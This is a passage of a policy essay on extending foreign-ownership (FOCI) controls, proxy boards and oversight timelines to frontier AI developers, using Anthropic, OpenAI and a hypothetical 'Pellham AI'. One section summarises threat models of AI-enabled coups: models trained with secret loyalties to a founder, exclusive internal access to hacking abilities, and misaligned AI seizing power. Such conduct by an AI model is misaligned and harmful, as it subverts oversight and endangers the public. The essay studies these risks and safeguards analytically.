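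InterCapital, an investment firm, describes three of Anthropic's computing deals:

- Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. At about the same time, Amazon committed up to $25 billion in new investment, on top of the $8 billion it had already put in.
- Broadcom will supply Anthropic with about 3.5 gigawatts of capacity using Google's AI chips from 2027 through 2031.
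- Anthropic pays SpaceX, which is also a rival in AI, $1.25 billion a month for the use of two computing clusters. The contract runs until May 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice.

If SpaceX gave notice, Anthropic would have three months to replace computing capacity worth $15 billion a year. It might have to delay a training run or limit how much customers could use its models. SpaceX could cause this without owning a share, appointing a director or casting a vote. Proxy holders on Anthropic's board would face the same problem as the founders. A longer notice period would protect the company from this pressure better than any change to its board.

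The memory chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix have also invested in Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, a page by Augment, a firm that trades private companies' shares. A supplier that is short of chips could favor the AI company it partly owns, or ask for something in return for doing so.

Suppliers have reasons to be careful with this power. If Amazon cut Anthropic off, it would damage an investment of up to $33 billion and lose one of its largest customers. Anthropic also has several suppliers and can shift some work between them. PitchBook still counted Anthropic's dependence on its suppliers as a risk that investors should price in, and wanted to see a credible plan for using several suppliers after 2029. An abrupt break is unlikely because Anthropic and its suppliers depend on each other, but suppliers could still apply quieter pressure over prices, product launches or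 access to new models.

Limits on share ownership can also shift an investor's influence from shareholding to lending. Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of Class N shares at the expected price. If the full purchase would take Google above an ownership threshold in the contract, Anthropic can sell it fewer shares and borrow the remaining money from it by issuing a note. A lender can have a good deal of power if the borrower gets into trouble, because it can demand repayment or ask for concessions in return for waiting.

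### What would the government's form reveal?

Several questions in the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (SF 328, 2025) cover the kinds of ties Anthropic has with its cloud providers. The table treats Amazon and Google as if they were foreign companies.

| Question on the May 2025 form | When a company must answer yes | What Anthropic might have to disclose |
|---|---|---|
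| 1. Shares | A foreign person owns at least 5% of any class | Both companies' stakes |
| 5. Contracts | It has any agreement or arrangement with a foreign person | The cloud and chip deals |
| 6. Debt | It owes anything to a foreign person, or to a US firm that foreigners own or control | Any note held by Google |
| 7. Revenue | At least 5% comes from one foreign person, or 15% from all of them together | Perhaps the marketplace sales, though the final customers are other companies |

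The instructions require a company with foreign debt to list any collateral, explain how much of the company a lender would own if it converted its loan into shares, and identify terms that would let outsiders take over operations. Another question covers the power to direct a company's decisions. An investigator with honest answers to these questions would know a lot about who can put pressure on an AI developer.

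However, every question about outside influence on the company concerns foreign persons. Amazon, Google and SpaceX are American, so Anthropic's dealings with them would not require a "yes" to any of these questions.

Meanwhile, an AI developer would have to report many foreign ties that hardly matter. Question 5 sets no minimum contract size, so a subscription sold to one person in Lisbon is technically a contract with a foreign person. Under the instructions, companies aren't expected to check every customer's nationality, and those with many small foreign dealings may report totals by country. Even so, NISPPAC (2026), the committee through which industry advises the government on classified contracting, heard in March that companies needed months to answer the question about foreign agreements, although the official estimate for the whole form is 100 minutes.

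The revenue threshold has also become stricter. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reports that the May 2025 revision cut the limit for all foreign revenue combined from 30% to 15%. If 20% of Pellham's subscribers' money came from abroad, it would have answered "no" under the old form and "yes" under the new one. (The government has revised the form again, in February 2026 according to GSA's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2026), so the numbering of the questions may have changed.)

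#### Foreign owners of AI developers

Some foreign stakes in frontier developers would deserve a review. The largest well-documented one belongs to SoftBank, the Japanese investment group. By October 1, 2026, it had invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI for a stake of about 13%. 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026) reports that SoftBank paid the last $30 billion in equal installments in April, July and October, and sold bonds to fund the final one.

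Under the usual FOCI rules, SoftBank's 13% stake in OpenAI would probably require only a board resolution, or a security control agreement if SoftBank could name a director. Neither would much affect who runs OpenAI.

SoftBank is both an investor in OpenAI and a supplier to it, like Amazon at Anthropic, and it has creditors of its own. Singh (2026), in *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?*, describes a $10 billion loan to SoftBank with safeguards tied to its OpenAI shares, and billions of dollars that SoftBank has committed to data centers for OpenAI to use. SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 16.58% on November 20, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble* (2026). If SoftBank ran short of cash, its lenders might have some influence over when it sold its OpenAI stake and to whom. Question 6 wouldn't reveal this, because it covers what the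 company owes and not what its shareholders owe, but the form's final, catch-all question might.

Gulf state funds have also invested, including Abu Dhabi's MGX in OpenAI and the Qatar Investment Authority in Anthropic. It is hard to establish how large these stakes are now, partly because share prospectuses generally name only owners above 5%. The SF 328 could help, because a company that answers "yes" to the first question must also identify foreign owners from the same country whose combined holdings reach 5%. It would therefore have to identify two Abu Dhabi funds that held 3% each. But a government fund with a 3% stake and an agreement to build a large data center might get most of its influence from the data center.

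### Does DCSA have enough people?

DCSA would be overstretched supervising companies of this size. According to *Industrial Security* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, the agency oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and 5,500 classified computer systems. In fiscal year 2025, DCSA had 479 people for this work and spent $163.2 million, less than Anthropic takes in on an average day.

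DCSA completed 4,634 security reviews that year, which GAO says is less than 40% of the inspections it is supposed to do. DCSA officials told the auditors that for every year they postpone a review, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more security vulnerabilities. In 2023 the agency asked the Pentagon for more staff and presented options, preferring one that would add 436 people in the field. Two years later, the responsible office had adopted none of the options and said the request lacked supporting data.

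These figures cover all cleared facilities, most of which have no foreign owner. The number that DCSA reviews for FOCI is smaller and harder to pin down, as is the number of mitigation agreements in force. The law firm Pillsbury describes the May 2026 proposal on unclassified contracts, with its 37,740 affected entities, as a nearly twentyfold expansion of FOCI review. It doesn't give a starting figure, but

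37,740 ÷ 20 = 1,887

so the firm presumably has a base of about 1,900 entities in mind.

Many companies would report no significant foreign ties, and DCSA could deal with them quickly, so the new workload wouldn't be twenty times larger. But even if only one in ten needed real attention, the agency would have about 3,800 more cases, roughly twice its current total based on Pillsbury's figure. DCSA added 76 people in fiscal year 2025, and 42 of them went to headquarters, partly for an expanded duty to vet companies.

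AI companies would also be difficult cases because their ownership changes often. Industry representatives told GAO that DCSA can take a year to approve a reported change, such as a new owner, and that its computer system accepts only one change at a time from each facility. OpenAI received three separate $10 billion payments from SoftBank in the first ten months of 2026. If each had required a year-long approval, DCSA would not have started reviewing the third until 2028. The proposed rule, by contrast, would give a company three business days to report a change that might put it under FOCI, and ten to start work on any measures DCSA recommended.

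The capacity problem is more manageable than these numbers suggest, because there are so few frontier developers. Suppose Congress created a separate office to supervise ten of them, with 20 people for each. At DCSA's average spending of about $341,000 per employee, which includes the cost of developing new software, the office would need

200 × $341,000 ≈ $68 million a year.

That is 0.1% of Anthropic's current annualized revenue. The developers could fund the office through a fee, but it might then be reluctant to upset them. The companies would also have compliance costs. The law firm Ward & Berry's *Expanded FOCI Oversight Is Coming* notes that the May proposal doesn't explain how contractors should account for the costs of mitigation. A defense contractor can sometimes recover such costs through the prices it charges the government, but Pellham does so little defense work that it would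 have to pass nearly all of them on to its investors and ordinary customers.

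## Can government-approved oversight keep pace with model releases?

Even a well-staffed oversight office could be too slow for an AI company. If the government had to approve each model at the pace of FOCI ownership reviews, which take about nine months, it would soon fall behind new releases.

A mitigation agreement decides who votes the shares and who appoints the directors, and those rules cover every model without the government having to approve each release. Rapid releases are more of a problem for the overseers' day-to-day work. A controller can also benefit from a model long before the company releases it.

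### How long the defense system takes

DCSA doesn't publish a standard processing time for facility clearances. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, Jones's guide on a jobs site for people with clearances, quotes the agency as saying it is "unable to provide a timeline". According to Jones, DCSA handles 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year and returns 67% of them as incomplete.

The best figures come from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government and interviewed contractors in the second half of 2025. MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026) found that DCSA takes 40 weeks on average to approve a company's SF 328 ownership form. Three interviewees had waited about two years, and DCSA sent their companies no questions in the first year. A foreign-owned company that is new to classified work can wait up to three years after applying for a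 clearance to get one.

After a company negotiates its mitigation agreement, DCSA may take from several months to more than two years to sign the final version. Companies can usually start work under interim measures, but these are often stricter than the agreement itself. Such measures kept one company from getting commercial technology from its parent for over a year. Under the rules in the eCFR, a company that already holds a clearance may keep it while negotiating in good faith, provided no classified information appears to be at risk.

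Approval is slow even for small changes. DCSA took 19 months to finalise one company's updated proxy agreement, although most of the changes were administrative. Other approvals took one to ten months, and companies need approval for matters as minor as linking their website to the parent company's.

These figures may exaggerate the usual delay. Only 21 of MITRE's sources had FOCI expertise, and companies with bad experiences have more reason to talk about them. The interviewees generally accepted that foreign ownership is a real risk. MITRE concluded that the government should make the process faster and more flexible without reducing its requirements.

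New outside directors and proxy holders also need personal clearances. A government progress report, *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)*, gives averages of 92 days for Secret and 205 days for Top Secret, but counts only the fastest 90% of cases. DCSA has since begun to report an average for all cases, which ClearanceJobs reports as 243 days for Top Secret. More than half of that time is spent deciding the case after the investigation ends. A company can avoid the wait by choosing people who are already cleared, which is one reason these boards have so many retired officials.

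Once the agreement is in force, required meetings and reviews are fairly infrequent. DCSA's template requires proxy holders to meet at least four times a year and each of them to attend at least half of the meetings. If they met only four times, a proxy holder could comply by attending twice. *How FOCI Boards Work*, a guide from the security contractor ISI Defense, reports that many security committees meet more often than their quarterly minimum when the company is changing. Besides the annual compliance review, DCSA's inspectors are supposed to review cleared facilities every 12 or 18 months, according to GAO.

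The May 2026 proposal on unclassified contracts looks much faster, because it would give a company 90 days to carry out mitigation. Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm, reports that public comments called this unrealistic when DCSA's reviews often take 40 weeks or more. The deadline may also be softer than it looks. Friedman, Nagel and colleagues (2026), in *Got It Covered?*, read it as starting again after each triggering contract action, such as a modification. If the Pentagon modified Pellham AI's contract every two months to add a new model, Pellham might never reach day 90. (It would still have to stay eligible in DCSA's database.)

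### Anthropic's 2026 releases on the same calendar

Anthropic's releases between April and the end of the summer make a good comparison:

- Early April: Anthropic gave a small group of outside organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills. HSF Kramer, a law firm, describes the group as a few dozen cybersecurity vendors and major technology companies, plus the US government.
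- June 9: It released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* describes both as updates of Mythos Preview.
- June 12: It withdrew both models after the export-control directive.
- June 26 to July 1: It restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations and then, with a new classifier, Fable 5 to everyone.
- Later that summer: It launched Claude Opus 5, which was cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

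Now suppose that each of the defense system's clocks had started on April 1, just before Mythos Preview appeared.

| Defense process | Length | End date | Claude models launched in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation deadline in the May 2026 proposal | 90 days | June 30, 2026 | 3 |
| Gap between two quarterly meetings | About 91 days | July 1, 2026 | 3 |
| Average Top Secret clearance | 243 days | November 30, 2026 | At least 4 |
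| Average ownership review | 40 weeks | January 6, 2027 | At least 4 so far |
| Annual compliance review | 1 year | April 1, 2027 | At least 4 so far |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so one could count two launches in the first quarter instead of three. Either way, a committee that met on April 1 and July 1 would have missed a lot. Between those meetings, Anthropic launched Fable 5, lost it and retrained its safeguards, and the model returned on the day of the second meeting.

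The government itself was much quicker, because an order needs nobody's agreement. It withdrew the directive 18 days after issuing it, while an owner under a proxy agreement gets 20 days just to decide whether to veto a new proxy holder. The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to obey, and at about the same time it reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a smaller group of approved organisations.

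Overseeing models through sudden orders is hard on everyone who relies on them. HSF Kramer warns that this approach makes the rules volatile and prone to quick reversals. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government because its Canadian teams lost access to Anthropic's models. An owner-insulation scheme that relied on sudden orders would be fast but too unpredictable to plan around.

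### Most ownership rules don't depend on the product

Under a proxy agreement, the overseers don't have to approve the models, so quarterly meetings don't by themselves prevent them from governing a company that launches a major model every couple of months. At Calder Radar, the proxy holders vote Nordhav's shares, elect the directors and can amend the bylaws. None of these powers is tied to a particular radar. If Calder finished ten radars in a year, the proxy holders would still vote the same shares, and Nordhav would still have no right to tell them how.

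The same would be true if proxy holders voted the 60% of Pellham that belongs to its founder. They would choose the board, the board would choose the chief executive, and the chief executive would decide when to release a model. The chief executive could release one at any time without a government official's approval, and the founder still couldn't order or stop the release.

| Task | Does each new model add to the work? |
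|---|---|
| Voting the owner's shares | No |
| Appointing and removing directors | No |
| Choosing the chief executive and the head of security | No |
| Approving deals with the owner's other companies | Only if the model leads to new deals |
| Updating the list of people who can use or copy the weights | Yes |
| Checking the security of the servers that run the model | Yes |
| Deciding whether the model is safe to release | Yes |

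The tasks that grow with each release are mostly about security and safety, and the defense model doesn't include safety testing. DCSA doesn't judge whether Calder's radar works or whether selling it is wise. If the government had to check every AI model for dangerous abilities, it would have trouble keeping pace with releases, but this would be true even if the company had no dominant owner.

When a company moves quickly, oversight suffers more under the weaker agreements. According to DCSA's comparison of the two instruments, a special security agreement lets the owner keep the ordinary powers of ownership while outside directors monitor the decisions. The directors have to notice each decision the owner might be influencing, and a faster company makes more of them. A proxy agreement removes the owner from the decisions altogether, so there is less to monitor. Speed is therefore a reason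 to choose a stricter agreement, even though it looks more cumbersome.

The quarterly meeting is also only a minimum. Proxy holders can act at any time without a meeting if all of them sign a written decision, which three people can arrange by phone in an afternoon. They must report any improper pressure from the owner immediately.

The template lets the security committee approve some transactions without waiting for DCSA. If Calder wanted to do joint research with one of Nordhav's other companies on ordinary commercial terms, a majority of the committee could approve it and describe it to DCSA within ten days. But if Nordhav wanted to lend Calder an engineer, DCSA would have to approve the plan first, and the engineer might have left by the time the approval came. For this reason, MITRE's interviewees asked DCSA to approve categories of employees instead of named individuals.

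The defense system's worst delays come at the start, when DCSA reviews the owner and negotiates the agreement, and afterwards whenever a company needs permission to change something. A law for AI companies could deal with the first delay by giving them two years' notice, but the second is more serious. Pellham might rent a new cluster in March, change its security plan in May and hire a contractor with ties to the founder in June. If each change took DCSA ten months, Pellham would be asking permission for arrangements it had already stopped using.

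### Models are useful before their release

A release is easy to observe because the company announces it. But a finished model can write code, look for security flaws and help with AI research as soon as the company's own staff can run it. A controller who has access, or who directs the people who do, gets these benefits without releasing anything.

Public evidence on internal use is thin because companies choose what to disclose, but the gap between private and public models is clearly longer than a few days. Selected partners had Mythos Preview about two months before the public got Fable 5. Anthropic must have had it even longer, since it had to test the model before deciding that it was too dangerous for general use. The public version also came with strong limits on what users could do, so most customers never got the full abilities of the model that Anthropic and its partners were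 using.

The cryptography findings of December 5, which came from unreleased models, are a more dramatic example. Anthropic reportedly paused this research in October, at least five weeks before the public heard about the weaknesses. An owner who learned of such a flaw early could exploit it, sell it or trade on it before a reviewer waiting for the next product launch had anything to review.

AI research is the other major internal use. Jared Kaplan's December proposal to measure how much AI contributes to building its successors suggests Anthropic considers the contribution worth tracking. Suppose Pellham's newest model makes its researchers 50% more productive and they use it for four months before release. They would do six months' worth of research in that time, so the founder would start the next training run two months ahead, and competitors might not find out until the model came out.

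The June executive order only partly addresses this, because its 30-day window comes before a developer shares a model with trusted partners, but the developer's staff may have been using the model long before then.

Blocking a release can increase a controller's advantage. If a safety reviewer kept Pellham's model off the market for three months, customers and competitors would go without it while the founder's researchers continued to use it. The export-control directive had a similar gap. As the company described its terms, they didn't stop American staff from using the models internally.

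A standing rule could cover some of this as well. Pellham's agreement could bar the founder from using any unreleased model, or assigning anyone else to use one, except through a channel the proxy holders control. The rule should cover every model the company trains, without naming them, so that it applies to the next one automatically. Somebody would still have to check whether the founder was obeying it, which is harder to do four times a year.

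### Faster overseers and what they would cost

#### Full-time directors

Pellham could have proxy holders who work at the company every day. Three proxy holders paid $1 million a year each and ten staff paid $400,000 each would cost $7 million a year, or 0.35% of Pellham's revenue. They could sit in on research meetings, read test results as they arrive and learn about an internal model before it had been in use for months.

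Finding the right people is a much bigger problem than paying them. Proxy holders can't have earlier ties to the company, and many people who understand frontier AI well enough have worked for one of the few companies that build it, or hope to. A full-time proxy holder would also depend on the job more than a retired admiral with other income does. The defense template partly addresses this by fixing proxy holders' pay for their whole term, so the owner can't use it to reward or punish them. But they negotiate that pay with the owner before they start, which is a bigger concern when it's their whole salary.

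#### Power to halt a release

The proxy holders could authorize one person to stop a release for, say, 72 hours. The halt would then lapse unless a majority of them extended it. Directors on OpenAI's safety committee already have power over releases.

Suppose Pellham expects a new model to add 20% to its $2 billion revenue, or $400 million a year. A two-week halt would cost about

$400 million × 14 ÷ 365 ≈ $15 million.

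Halting a release is tolerable if it happens once a year, but a cautious official who halted every release could do serious damage. The power to halt should also cover internal use. Otherwise, a halt would leave the founder as one of the few people with access to the model.

#### Continuous logs

A record of who used an unreleased model, and for what, would let the overseers check the founder's compliance without being present. The terms of proxy agreements already require similar records. Calder must keep records of all visits and communications between its people and Nordhav's, and its annual report to DCSA must state that someone has reviewed them.

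At an AI company, the records would be enormous. If 800 Pellham employees each sent 150 prompts a day to internal models, the log would grow by 120,000 entries daily. Another AI system would have to screen most of them. The overseers would need to get that system from outside Pellham, since a founder who can shape the company's models might be able to shape the screener too. The log would also attract spies because it would contain the company's best research ideas.

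The defense system's experience with monitoring isn't very encouraging. MITRE's interviewees complained that their electronic communications plans made them filter emails from the parent company even though other controls already protected the sensitive information. Some had to switch to more expensive software to do the filtering. Logging every prompt could easily create the same kind of work without adding protection. It would be better to start by monitoring a few events that matter, such as someone copying the weights, turning off a safeguard or giving the founder's other companies access.

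#### Duties triggered by new capabilities

The last option is to tie reporting to specific events instead of a fixed schedule. The proposed procurement rule would do this for changes of ownership. An AI law could require Pellham to tell its overseers within three days when a model passes a specified test of hacking or research ability, and before anyone outside the testing team uses the model.

This would put oversight much closer to the moment a controller gains something. It would also give Pellham a reason not to run the test, so the law would have to require testing at fixed points, such as every month during training and again before staff could use the model widely. If each check delayed internal use by a week and Pellham built six such models a year, its researchers would spend six weeks a year waiting for a better tool. Letting a small group use the model during the check, with their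 activity logged, would reduce the disruption.

DCSA already struggles with its workload and couldn't simply add these reports to it, but the Pentagon is trying to modernise the wider process. In August 2026, the Pentagon sent GAO a plan that includes new risk-based timelines for security reviews, and it expects to finish the work by the end of September 2027.

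## Can the same limits be imposed on an American controller?

Pellham AI's founder is American, so even a fast and well-staffed DCSA would have no reason to review the founder's 60% of the votes. Part 117's definition of a foreign interest excludes US citizens, including naturalised ones. Elon Musk, born in South Africa, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin, born in Moscow, therefore raise no more FOCI concern than a US-born citizen.

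Congress could probably limit an American controller's votes, but it would need to pass a new statute. A cap on votes would be easier to defend in court than a transfer of those votes to people the government approves. Either measure would leave a popular founder with a lot of power.

### Who controls the main American developers?

| Developer | Who decides | Main source of control |
|---|---|---|
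| xAI, part of SpaceX | Elon Musk | Shares with ten votes each, which also elect most of the board |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Shares with ten votes each |
| Google, part of Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | Shares with ten votes each |
| OpenAI | Directors of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | The right to appoint and remove the company's directors |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | 50.1% of general votes for the founders; most board seats for the trust |

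SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026. Before selling shares to the public, it told investors in SpaceX's S-1 (2026) that Musk would be able to control the outcome of any matter needing shareholders' approval. The preliminary version leaves Musk's percentage blank, but ten votes per share go a long way. A block of these shares outvotes all the ordinary ones once it exceeds

1 ÷ 11 ≈ 9.1%

of the company's stock.

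Zuckerberg had about 61% of Meta's votes in 2025 with less than 15% of its shares. Page and Brin had slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes between them, so each needed the other's support to win a contested vote.

OpenAI is different because its most famous executive, Sam Altman, doesn't control it through shares. A restructuring in October 2025 gave OpenAI's foundation about 26% of the for-profit company and the power to choose the company's whole board. The public can't yet check the details in a prospectus. Wehner (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's S-1 was confidential and that the company hadn't decided when to go public (*OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

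Anthropic's founders get their 50.1% from a single share. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that new stock can't dilute it. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that.

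Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Lichtenberg reports that another 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of Anthropic, which implies a total of roughly 16.9 billion. The seven founders together therefore own

7 × 240 million ÷ 16.9 billion ≈ 10%

of the company but control more than half of the general votes. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their stake. That would cost them the votes attached to those ordinary shares, but they would keep the 50.1% that comes with the joint share.

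These arrangements are fairly normal. Lichtenberg cites data from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed them by 2.4 points. This doesn't prove that founder control helps, because the founders of the most promising companies can demand the most votes. But a law against founder control would disrupt a structure that investors often accept.

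### What is the limit supposed to prevent?

The strongest reason to insulate an AI company from an American controller is that a few insiders might use its models to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) develop this argument in *AI-enabled coups*. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and technicians, who can stop it if enough of them refuse. AI that can do their jobs would remove this obstacle.

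Forethought, the research group that published the report, names the leaders of frontier AI projects among the people most likely to attempt such a coup, along with heads of state and military officials. It warns that an AI workforce could be loyal only to an institution's leaders, that models could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and that a few people could have exclusive access to abilities useful in a coup, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

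Suppose Pellham's founder secretly has a small team train a model to favor the founder in rare, important situations. The Pentagon buys the model and tests it, but the tests don't include any of those situations. Pellham then uses the model to help train its successor, which might pick up the same loyalty. The founder could instead skip this training and use an unreleased model to plan and hack while everyone else waits for the public version.

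There are several reasons to doubt this. Nobody has documented an attempt, and the argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at more than hacking. Even if the plotters could break into a ministry's computers, they would still have to govern a country whose army and population object.

Exclusive access may also be hard to keep. OpenAI and Anthropic each found cryptographic weaknesses separately, so a plotter with a strong competitor might not have the only powerful model for long.

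There is little evidence about secret loyalties in AI models. Users quickly noticed the changes to Grok's instructions, which suggests that crude manipulation is easy to catch. A loyalty trained into a model would be much harder to notice if it rarely affected the model's answers.

The AI might not obey the plotter either. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a coup attempt would make it very easy for misaligned AI systems, meaning ones with goals of their own, to take power. The plotter would have to trust the systems and couldn't easily use other people to control them. This risk is a good reason for a founder not to attempt a coup, but it makes any attempt more dangerous for everyone else.

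Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, check their models for secret loyalties and share access with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. None of these measures requires taking away anyone's votes. The case for a voting limit is that without one, a controller could repeal the rules and dismiss the people checking the models.

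### What would replace the word "foreign"?

The FOCI rules use citizenship to justify concern about an owner, to define exactly whom to exclude, and to identify a large group of people who can take the owner's place. A law for American controllers would need a substitute for citizenship in each of these roles.

#### A reason for suspicion

DCSA doesn't have to show that Nordhav has done anything wrong. Nordhav is subject to Swedish law and might come under pressure from the Swedish government, which has interests of its own. Pellham's founder has no such obvious conflict with the United States.

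*The Corporate Governance of National Security* (Verstein, 2018), a study of FOCI boards, argues that judging risk by owners' citizenship misses some risky American companies. Its main example is Boeing, which earned about 58% of its revenue outside the United States in 2014 and did some of its engineering in Russia. Verstein thinks Boeing arguably faced more foreign pressure than a Maryland company with a few Canadian shareholders, yet the FOCI rules couldn't apply to it. The study recommends making the rules available for companies with entirely American shareholders, but using them less often overall because they are costly.

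But the pressure on Boeing still comes from a foreign country. Pellham's founder could be a problem without any foreign ties, simply by wanting more power. The law would have to treat the amount of power itself as the concern, much as conflict-of-interest rules stop even honest judges from hearing their own cases. That is a reasonable basis, but the law would restrict people who have behaved well, and Congress would have to decide how much power is too much.

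#### A clear line

Citizenship usually determines whether someone is a foreign interest, but a voting threshold is harder to apply to real companies. A 25% threshold would cover Musk and Zuckerberg, but it might cover only one of Page and Brin, who each have roughly a quarter of Alphabet's votes. It would cover Anthropic's seven founders only if the law counted them as a group instead of dividing their joint share among them. It would cover OpenAI's foundation, because the foundation appoints the board, but not Altman, who runs the company.

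The law would also have to identify people acting for the controller. Nordhav's representatives are easy to find because Nordhav employs them. Pellham's founder might have a spouse with shares, a foundation that lends money to the company and an old friend on the board. A lawyer could fairly easily write a rule that covers the spouse, but it would be harder to write one that covers the friend.

#### People to take the owner's place

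Proxy holders can replace Nordhav because the government presumes that cleared US citizens will put American security ahead of a Swedish parent's wishes. Even with that presumption, good replacements are hard to find. Verstein gives the example of General Dyestuff, one of the German-owned chemical companies that the United States seized during the Second World War. The official in charge removed 80% of the board, including the president, Ernst Halbach, for being a front for the enemy. The new managers knew too little about the business, and the company struggled. The official then brought Halbach back as a consultant, and he soon earned more than the chief executive.

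Modern FOCI boards sometimes have a milder version of this problem. Verstein's interviewees mentioned a retired senior officer who couldn't use a laptop and another whose jargon only a longtime assistant could translate.

A loyal American with a clearance could still be devoted to Pellham's founder, so the law would need to require independence from the founder as well as technical knowledge, which would leave far fewer candidates. The law would also have to specify who chooses among them, since officials might have their own reasons for wanting influence over Pellham.

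### Proxy agreements depend on consent

Nordhav signed an agreement giving up its votes at Calder Radar so that Calder could keep its clearance. Pellham's founder doesn't need a clearance and would have no reason to sign a similar agreement.

Nordhav signed away its votes as a shareholder. American courts protect such votes because they give directors their authority. Using figures from about 2015, Verstein counted nearly 400 companies with FOCI boards and found that government-approved members dominated about 90% of those boards. At 76 of the companies, proxy holders voted in the owner's place.

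The agreements are also meant to override the duties that directors owe shareholders under state law. Outside directors must fulfil those duties in a way they believe serves the national interest. Verstein writes that, in theory, this could require directors to make a trivial improvement in security at outrageous expense to the company. Owners also have little recourse against a bad director. A former senior official told Verstein that they knew of no director being removed during their five years in the job.

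The legal basis for such large changes was thin. Verstein found no statute that mentioned these governance arrangements, and federal rules didn't mention them until 2014. One government negotiator said the "real" template was the one on a personal computer. Such arrangements can still work because the company agrees to the terms as part of a deal.

Companies don't always consent freely. A contractor may invest heavily in a project before learning that the work has become too sensitive for its foreign owner. One director told Verstein that a $2 billion company had spent $30 million to keep an unclassified contract from undermining its classified work. A senior official replied, "It would have cost you $2 billion to be non-compliant." Verstein still calls the system mostly voluntary, because a company can turn down the foreign investment or give up the work.

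Congress could offer AI companies a different bargain, with benefits such as protection from some lawsuits or access to federal land for data centers. It might also try to treat permission to sell a frontier model as the benefit, but two Supreme Court cases point in different directions on whether it can.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed the government to require pesticide makers to hand over trade secrets in order to sell their products, provided the companies knew the terms when they did so. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it refused to let the government demand part of farmers' raisin crop in return for permission to sell the rest. It distinguished *Monsanto* on the ground that raisins are "a healthy snack," not "dangerous pesticides."

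A model that can break into power grids is more like a pesticide. But Monsanto had to provide information about its products' hazards, while Pellham's founder would have to give up votes, which are much less directly connected to the hazard.

### Could Congress take the votes anyway?

Suppose Congress decides that nobody may cast more than 20% of the votes in a company with a covered frontier model. Pellham's founder has 60%, so Congress must also decide what happens to the 40% above the limit.

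If nobody casts them, only 60 votes remain. The founder has 20 of those, or 33%, and is still the largest shareholder. The Canadian pension fund's 12 votes now make up

12 ÷ 60 = 20%

of the total, compared with 12% before. A law meant to restrain an American would have increased a foreign investor's influence. Congress could avoid this by letting government-approved proxy holders cast the 40 votes, but that would be harder to defend in court.

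#### Takings

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. Courts usually weigh the owner's economic loss, what the owner could reasonably expect when investing, and the kind of action the government took. Pellham's founder would keep the shares, any dividends and the right to sell. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court let the government ban the sale of eagle feathers that people already owned, because losing one part of an owner's rights is not automatically a taking.

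The regulation of electricity and gas companies is an even better precedent. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reorganize utility groups, including when their structure unfairly distributed voting power among shareholders. The Supreme Court upheld the act's main provisions in two cases in 1946. The act applied to American owners, and the SEC didn't have to prove they were disloyal.

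The comparison is imperfect because shareholders in a broken-up utility group normally received a share of what came out of it, while Pellham's founder would simply lose votes. Congress also repealed the act in 2005. But the cases show that Congress can restructure the control of private companies when it has a good economic reason.

Giving the founder's votes to proxy holders looks more like a seizure. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by giving union organisers a right to enter farms, even though the owners kept their land. That case involved physical access, so it is unclear whether courts would apply it to votes.

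If they did, the government could still take the votes by paying for them. Say Pellham is worth $90 billion, the founder owns a quarter of it, and control makes those shares worth 10% more. The compensation would be about

$22.5 billion × 10% ≈ $2.3 billion.

Congress could reduce the loss by restoring the shares' votes when the founder sells them. Verstein discusses a similar proposal by the law professors Ronald Gilson and Curtis Milhaupt, under which shares would have no votes while a foreign government's investment fund owned them. Anthropic already does something like this with its business partners Amazon and Google. It told investors that their non-voting shares generally become ordinary voting shares when they pass to an unaffiliated buyer.

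Verstein objects that silencing large shareholders removes a check on managers for as long as those shareholders hold the stock. This objection is serious when the shareholder is an outsider who watches the managers closely. It is much weaker at a company like Pellham if the founder is also the chief executive, because the founder's votes then protect the founder's own position as manager.

#### Due process

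Congress wouldn't need to hold a separate hearing before passing a law that applied the same threshold to everyone. But if an agency decided that a particular person controlled Pellham, that person would have a right to know why and to respond.

Even foreign owners have some due process protection. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the president had ordered an American company with Chinese owners to sell several wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court held that the company should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, but didn't require the government to reveal classified evidence. A founder who fell under the law because of the NSA's secret cyber test might therefore never see the most important evidence against them.

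#### Equal treatment

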